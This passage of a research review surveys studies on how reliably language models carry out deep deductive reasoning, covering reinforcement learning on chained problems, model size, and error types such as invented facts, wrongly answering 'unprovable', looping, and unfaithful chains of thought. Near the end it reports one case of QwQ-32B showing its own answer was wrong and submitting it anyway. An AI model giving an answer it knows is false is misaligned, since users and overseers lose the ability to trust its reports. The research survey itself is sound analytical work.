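The same formula predicts that training would raise pass@256 on deeper problems. On a 100-step problem, the base model would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost never be enough. The trained model would succeed on about 8% of attempts and would almost always solve the problem within 256. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming tests that don't sort problems by depth, so their results can't show whether this happens.

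### Composing functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did control depth in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing adjacent duplicates. The functions had names like "func_16" that didn't reveal what they did.

Next, they used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, with a reward only for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that the model had not practised in this second stage. For comparison, they gave other copies of the model different training:

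| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | With three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function solutions | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

On chains of four functions, two more than in training, accuracy rose from 1% to about 15%. Both the type of problem and the training method mattered, since neither practice on single functions nor fine-tuning on pairs had much effect on longer chains.

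Yuan and colleagues repeated the pass@*k* comparison at each depth, using a copy trained on both single functions and pairs. With one or two functions, the trained copy's advantage over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. With five functions, the advantage grew from 4 percentage points on one attempt to about 25 points on 1,024 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, another study with tightly controlled pretraining, also found that reinforcement learning enabled the model to solve problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

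At a 50% threshold, the model's maximum reliable depth was 1 after practice on single functions and only 2 after practice on pairs. Some of what it learned carried over to three and four functions, but not enough to make it reliable at those depths.

The benefit of this training also depended on what the model already knew. Yuan and colleagues tested some of their models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For a model that had learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on the string problems raised accuracy with three numbers from about 17% to 35%. A model that hadn't learned the basics failed completely after the same reinforcement learning.

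A gain in the number of steps a model can carry out can overstate its gain in depth. In Countdown, for example, the expressions (*a* + *b*) × (*c* + *d*) and *a* + (*b* × (*c* − *d*)) both have three operations, but the first has depth 2 and the second has depth 3. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that reinforcement learning helped models use more numbers, and therefore more operations, than they had practised with. However, the models learned shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and still had trouble with some of the lopsided ones.

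### Training at the edge of a model's ability

Researchers rarely know everything a released model saw in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoids this problem by using small models trained from scratch. The models had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

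The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the model, using problems of varying difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not. When they trained a copy on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose both in that range and at 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

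Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains the conflicting results about reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues used mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers well, so there was little left to discover. ProRL, which runs reinforcement learning for longer than usual, improved results on synthetic problems that base models did poorly on. The explanation also fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model gained most in pass@*k* on the chains it could hardly ever solve before.

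Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could add. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, the model could solve problems with up to 20 operations in the new setting after reinforcement learning, even if the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

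They also tested mid-training, an extra round of ordinary next-token training on problems like those used later for reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, a model given mid-training and then reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than one given reinforcement learning alone. A model that got mostly mid-training did best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while one that got mostly reinforcement learning did best on those with 15 to 20.

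These experiments show cause and effect more clearly than any comparison of released models. But they used tiny models trained only on word problems, so the percentages don't carry over to models like GPT-5.5. Also, the number of operations measures a proof's length, not its depth.

### R-HORIZON: chaining problems together

*R-HORIZON* (2025) describes a way to make deeper problems by chaining existing ones. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12 and the second problem contains the number 30. The prompt replaces the 30 with "the first answer plus 18", so a model must solve the first problem before it can solve the second. The second problem is no harder than before if the first answer is right. A chain counts as solved only if every answer is correct.

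DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the AIME 2025 competition, but only 24.6% of chains of five such problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Part of the shortfall may come from the limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, averages 11,394 tokens on one AIME 2024 problem, so five of them would take about 57,000.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's written reasoning. The table shows its accuracy on mathematics problems from the MATH500 set, given one at a time and in chains of eight.

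| Training problems | Single problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on chains of four problems barely changed the model's accuracy on single problems, but it more than quadrupled accuracy on chains of eight. If errors were independent, the model would have solved about 59% of chains of eight before training and 64% after. Training therefore closed most of the gap between the accuracy expected from single problems and the model's actual accuracy on these chains.

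Some of that gain may have come from better pacing. Before training, models often used too many tokens on the first problems or stopped after answering only some of them. After training on chains, the model wrote shorter answers and divided its tokens more evenly among the problems. This raises the measured maximum reliable depth without necessarily reducing deductive mistakes.

### h1: making the chains longer gradually

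Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, also chained problems together, but increased the length in stages. In one of their examples, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Other copies got the same amount of computation but different training problems:

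| Training problems | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| Lengths 1 to 5 in stages | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

The improvement on chains came mostly from better handling of the links between problems. The score on chains of two rose from 35% to 58.5%, but better accuracy on single problems alone would have raised it to only about 38%.

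Motwani and colleagues argue that training in stages works better because the model gets rewards more often. At the start, the model solved about one in three chains of length two, but only one in 28 of length five and none of length eight. When almost every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if training starts on the longest chains, but only polynomially if the length rises in stages.

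Training on one length also made the next length easier to learn. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7%. Beyond the trained range it was far from reliable, solving 3.5% of chains of six and 2.2% of chains of eight, compared with none of either before training. With 128 attempts, its advantage over the base model on chains of six to eight was much clearer, further evidence against the view that the base model could already solve everything.

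At a 50% threshold, the staged training raised the maximum reliable length from one problem to two, even though the model had practised on chains of five. Each problem takes several steps, so the gain in deductive steps is larger than one but still modest.

The training also improved some other kinds of reasoning. Accuracy on propositional logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on geometry and a game-simulation task fell slightly.

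### Larger models or better training?

Larger models usually hold up better on long chains. In *R-HORIZON*, R1-Qwen-7B fell from 93.6% on single MATH500 problems to 0% on chains of 16. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of R1 reasoning fell 34 points less. The smaller model's mistakes typically came after 4,000 to 6,000 tokens and the larger one's after 8,000 to 10,000. Sinha and colleagues also found that larger models held up better in their running-total test.

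*Composition-RL* (2026) compares the effects of model size and training problems. The researchers trained models of four sizes with reinforcement learning, either on ordinary problems or on chains of two problems, and tested them on chains of three.

| Parameters | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
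| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains did about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model without that training. Training both on chains cut the gap between them from 30 points to 11. Someone comparing released models could easily attribute such a gain to size when it came from the choice of training problems, or the reverse.

### When reinforcement learning adds no depth

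In other studies, reinforcement learning failed to extend chains. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate mathematical skills greatly improved those skills but rarely helped models combine them. Yuan and colleagues had a similar result with single functions, and they suggest that the *OMEGA* training failed because it never rewarded combining skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their results. Its model could do each part of a chain separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement unless fine-tuning had already included two-part chains. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning started on chains too long for the model ever to earn a reward, while Yuan and colleagues started with two functions.

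An experiment in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports that explanation. On problems with four string functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning from the start stayed below 3% accuracy. After a supervised warm-up on combined functions, the model scored about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, so most of the gain in this case came from the warm-up.

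Ma and Anand (2026) found in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that a few fine-tuning examples that the model couldn't solve by a shortcut were enough to teach it to combine skills in programming tasks. Reinforcement learning preserved that ability but added no depth. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also found no meaningful gain on unfamiliar kinds of deduction problem from GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The models had already trained on the kind of problem used in the reinforcement learning, so they may have had little left to learn from it.

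*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) is a rare paper that directly separates the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It measured how much accuracy a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost for each extra link in a chain of facts. The loss was 2.40 percentage points per link at first, 1.95 after fine-tuning, and 1.35 after reinforcement learning on two-link questions. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for 43% of the improvement and reinforcement learning for 57%. Those shares apply to one model and one subject, and the training also rewarded reasoning that followed the known links between facts, which isn't done for most reasoning models.

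Where reinforcement learning does add depth, the amount of training computation it needs depends on the kind of logic. Wang and colleagues found that doubling the depth their model could learn took about twice as much computation when every rule had the form "if A then B", and about six times as much with their richest set of rules. If that sixfold increase per doubling held at greater depths, reasoning ten times as deep would take nearly 400 times the computation.

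## How have errors at the limit of reliable depth changed?

In 2022, GPT-3 models that failed on long proofs mostly made valid deductions that led away from the goal. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 more often overlook something stated in the prompt and conclude that no proof exists. Part of this difference comes from the tests, which gave older and newer models different tasks and different ways to answer.

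### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He checked whether each line of the models' reasoning on PrOntoQA was valid and whether it helped. Suppose that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The model has to show that Fae is not herbivorous. After concluding that Fae is a carnivore, it could also conclude that Fae is a mammal. That step is valid but doesn't lead to the goal, so Saparov and He call it misleading.

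The best model Saparov and He tested, a version of InstructGPT, made few logical mistakes. On five-step problems with invented categories, about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. At that error rate, about a quarter of five-step proofs would contain an invalid step. But failed proofs first left the correct path at a misleading step far more often than at an invalid one. The model sometimes returned to the correct path, but this became less likely the longer it stayed on the wrong branch.

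For smaller models from the same family, the first error was more likely to be an invalid or skipped step. All the models worked on the same problems and used the same answer format, so the kind of error changed with model size in this case.

### Invented facts and missed proofs

In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested four later standard models on problems whose proofs needed 12 rules. Every conclusion was provable, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole proof was valid. The table shows the results when the order of the rules in the prompt was unrelated to their order in the proof.

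| Model | Correct | Wrongly said there was no proof | Invented a rule or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0% | 34% | 66% |
| PaLM 2-L | 65.5% | 2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 82% | 4.5% | 13.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order the prompt listed them. When they reached a rule whose conditions they had not yet proved, they sometimes asserted the conditions without proof. When the prompt listed the rules in the order the proof needed them, GPT-4-turbo invented something in 3% of its answers and got 96.5% right.

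Wrongly denying that a proof exists is therefore older than reasoning models. GPT-3.5-turbo did it on more than half of these problems, and in 2020 the RoBERTa copy trained without any chains labeled most deep statements false.

### The links that R1 overlooked

Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts on graphs with lookaheads of 300 or more. A correct path always existed, but R1 answered that there was none in half of the attempts and gave a wrong path in the other half. Some attempts contained more than one kind of error.

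| Error in R1's reasoning | "No path" answers (of 20) | Wrong paths (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a listed link partway through | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a link leaving the starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

In one attempt, R1 looked for links leaving point 220, found one and wrote "That's the only one with 220 as the start." It had missed a second link, which led to the goal. After a mistake like this, R1 usually searched the remaining branch correctly and reached a dead end.

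The type of answer almost guarantees the large difference in invented links. Only one route in each graph reaches the goal, so any other complete path must contain a link that isn't in the list. In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, R1 had both overlooked a real link and invented one. Both kinds of answer may therefore often start with R1 missing the correct branch, after which it either reports that there is no path or invents a link to complete one.

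The standard models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, invented links more often than the reasoning models on the same graphs, in some settings in more than half of their answers. They generally did so less often at greater lookaheads, but Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute this to more incomplete paths and more "no path" answers, which contain no links. This could also partly explain the reasoning models' lower rate.

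### A growing bias towards "unprovable"

Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" on ProLong questions beyond depth 10. By depths 16 to 18, they gave this answer to the great majority of questions, although half were provable. GPT-5.5 showed a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable questions, each time because it labelled a condition unsupported when the text supported it. The reasoning summaries for GPT-5.5's wrong rejections show a similar pattern, in which it started the chain correctly but then marked a fact in the text as missing.

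Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that models give up when the chain becomes too long to follow. But a small, constant rate of oversights could produce the same bias. To show that a conclusion is provable, a model has to confirm every statement in the proof, while a single apparent gap is enough for "unprovable". Suppose a model goes through the whole proof and overlooks one in every 1,000 statements that it needs:

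| Depth | Statements in the proof | Provable questions the model would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 2% |
| 10 | 229 | 20% |
| 16 | 1,557 | 79% |
| 20 | 4,255 | 99% |

This imaginary model is just as careful at depth 20 as at depth 4, but it rejects almost every provable question at depth 20.

Oversights probably don't fully explain the errors, because the strongest models wrote too little at depth 20 to list every statement. Tran and Saparov's graph test provides separate evidence of early stopping, since GPT-5.6 Luna stopped searching sooner when it could answer "none of these".

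Many of the correct rejections on ProLong were also made for the wrong reasons. In 34 of its 84 correct rejections at depth 22, GPT-5.5 named the missing fact. In another 21 it blamed something provable, in 15 it gave a vague or incomplete argument, and in 14 it gave only the answer. OpenAI releases only summaries of the reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may have found the missing fact in some of the 29 cases in the last two groups. The share of correct rejections with the right reason is therefore between 40% and 75%.

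DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full reasoning is available, identified the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections. These percentages are approximate because Al-Negheimish and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to sort the explanations and checked only a tenth of them by hand.

### What each error does to a yes/no score

Very different errors can produce the same score on a test in which half the questions are provable:

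| What the model does on every question | Provable questions | Unprovable questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks something and answers "unprovable" | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Invents something and answers "provable" | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Takes a wrong branch and then guesses | Half right | Half right | 50% |
| Repeats itself until it runs out of tokens | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |

At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91 of the unprovable questions right and at most three of the provable ones, for a score of no more than 47%. A model that guessed at random would have a similar score, but it would get about half of each kind right. With the same accuracy on each kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored about 12% if 90% of the questions had been provable and about 82% if only 10% had been. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of question would reveal the bias.

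Overlooking a link has a different effect on DeepRD's graphs, where every problem has a solution and the model must write it out. The model then scores zero whether it answers "no path" or invents a route. R1's fall to zero on those graphs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fall to about 50% on ProLong could therefore come from the same kind of mistake.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In the Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, Chapra and colleagues compared each model's written steps with the correct sequence of states. In 14.5% of correct answers, at least one earlier step was wrong. The share varied widely between tasks:

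| Model | Symbolic | Grid | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8% | 21% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 1% | 62% |
| DeepSeek's standard chat model | 12% | 6% | 13% |

The social figures are based on very few correct answers. Claude got about 25 of 400 social problems right and Gemini about 13, so the 56% and 62% represent roughly 14 and 8 lucky answers.

The tasks also differ in how a model can make a mistake and still answer correctly. In the social task, the question is about one pair of agents, so a model can be wrong about other pairs. In the symbolic task, a later operation can overwrite a variable's wrong value.

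When Claude failed, its first wrong step came after an average of about 18 updates on the symbolic task, eight on the grid and four on the social task. Across all models, 69.5% of failures on the symbolic task came from breaking the rule that the seven variables must hold different digits. The models could do the arithmetic but did not keep track of which digits were already in use.

The 14.5% comes only from standard models, so it can't show whether reasoning models get lucky more or less often. But at least a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections on ProLong rested on a false reason, so the problem has not gone away.

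### Reasoning that goes in circles

Early language models such as GPT-2 often repeated the same text over and over. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that the problem became less severe as models grew and instruction training improved, but returned with reasoning models. They tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics and counted a response as looping if it repeated one passage at least 20 times.

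At a temperature of zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose reasoning it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Pipis and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which the training text takes the right next step 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. The student model has not learned to distinguish the right step from four other possible steps, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Returning to the start, still at 30%, is now the most likely choice, so at a temperature of zero the model does it every time.

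Small transformers trained on graph problems looped in this way, though real reasoning models are more complicated. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped on a problem about divisibility by 22, but for a different reason. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. The added randomness helped them leave a loop but did not make them better at finding the next step.

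Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, compared more types of model on 700 problems designed to cause loops, including the Tower of Hanoi, path planning and logical paradoxes. Loops of repeated digits were common in every type of open model. Loops of repeated statements were mainly a problem for open reasoning models:

| Type of model | Responses with repeated statements |
|---|---|
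| Base models | 0.2–2.1% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0–2.9% |
| Open reasoning models | 4.3–44.9% |
| Models accessed through an API, with thinking on | 0.3–4.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 had statement loops in only 0.3% of responses, even on problems chosen to provoke loops. The API models ran with their default settings, so their results are not strictly comparable with the rest. Looping is a new source of failure for some reasoning models, but it probably did little to limit the reasoning depth of the strongest models of 2025.

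### Do late steps still affect the answer?

A model can write a long argument without using all of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by changing one step in a correct chain, deleting everything after it, and measuring how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. They conclude that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps add little or do harm.

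Their results on deduction don't fit this conclusion well. On PrOntoQA chains of 16 steps, influence peaked at the last step for two of the three models and at step 11 for the third, Gemma-2-9B. Gemma got 99% of these problems right, but damaging its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer on average, so it probably wasn't relying on the written steps.

The method also makes late steps hard to assess. If changing a late step has little effect, the step may be useless, or the earlier steps may already have determined the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tested only standard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly on problems those models could solve, so the results provide little evidence about errors at the limit of reliable depth or about change between generations.

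Reasoning models can also ignore a late step. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes a test of 15 mathematics problems in which QwQ-32B showed that its own answer was wrong and then submitted it anyway. This single case doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

### A real change or different tests?

LogicGraph shows how much the task can influence the type of error. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models, most of them from 2025, conclusions that were always provable and asked for as many proofs of each as they could write. The models often invented intermediate results or drew conclusions from too few premises. For example, a Qwen3 model was given the premises that a research team had done its fieldwork in spring or summer, and that summer fieldwork would complete the study. It ignored the spring case and concluded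 that the study was complete.

Thinking reduced these errors, raising the share of valid proofs from 14% to 77% for Qwen3-235B and from 36% to 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But reasoning models still invent things when asked to produce proofs, even if their most visible error on yes/no questions is wrongly answering "unprovable".

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also report that logical errors were much more common than misreadings of the prompt. Their method partly guarantees this result, because the language model that labelled the failed steps had to choose a type of logical error for each one, while marking a misreading was optional. If the tested model overlooked a fact and drew a conclusion without it, the step would still count as a logical error.

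Comparisons on identical problems are more reliable, and not all of them show more wrong rejections. GPT-4-turbo wrongly denied that a proof existed far less often than GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, a 2025 study of logical fallacies, more capable models were no more accurate overall, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched mistakes that a theory of human reasoning predicts. The kind of error therefore changed with the models' general ability, but the study did not measure depth.

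The bias towards "unprovable" may depend more on how far a problem exceeds a model's limit than on when the model came out. GPT-3.5-turbo solved almost none of the 12-rule problems, while GPT-4-turbo solved most. On ProLong, the bias grew with depth and was milder in GPT-5.5, the model with the greatest reliable depth. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an exception. It solved none of the 12-rule problems, but its output contained invented rules or facts more often than a claim that no proof existed. A fair comparison would test each model at the depth where it solves half the problems and check every step, which none of these studies did.
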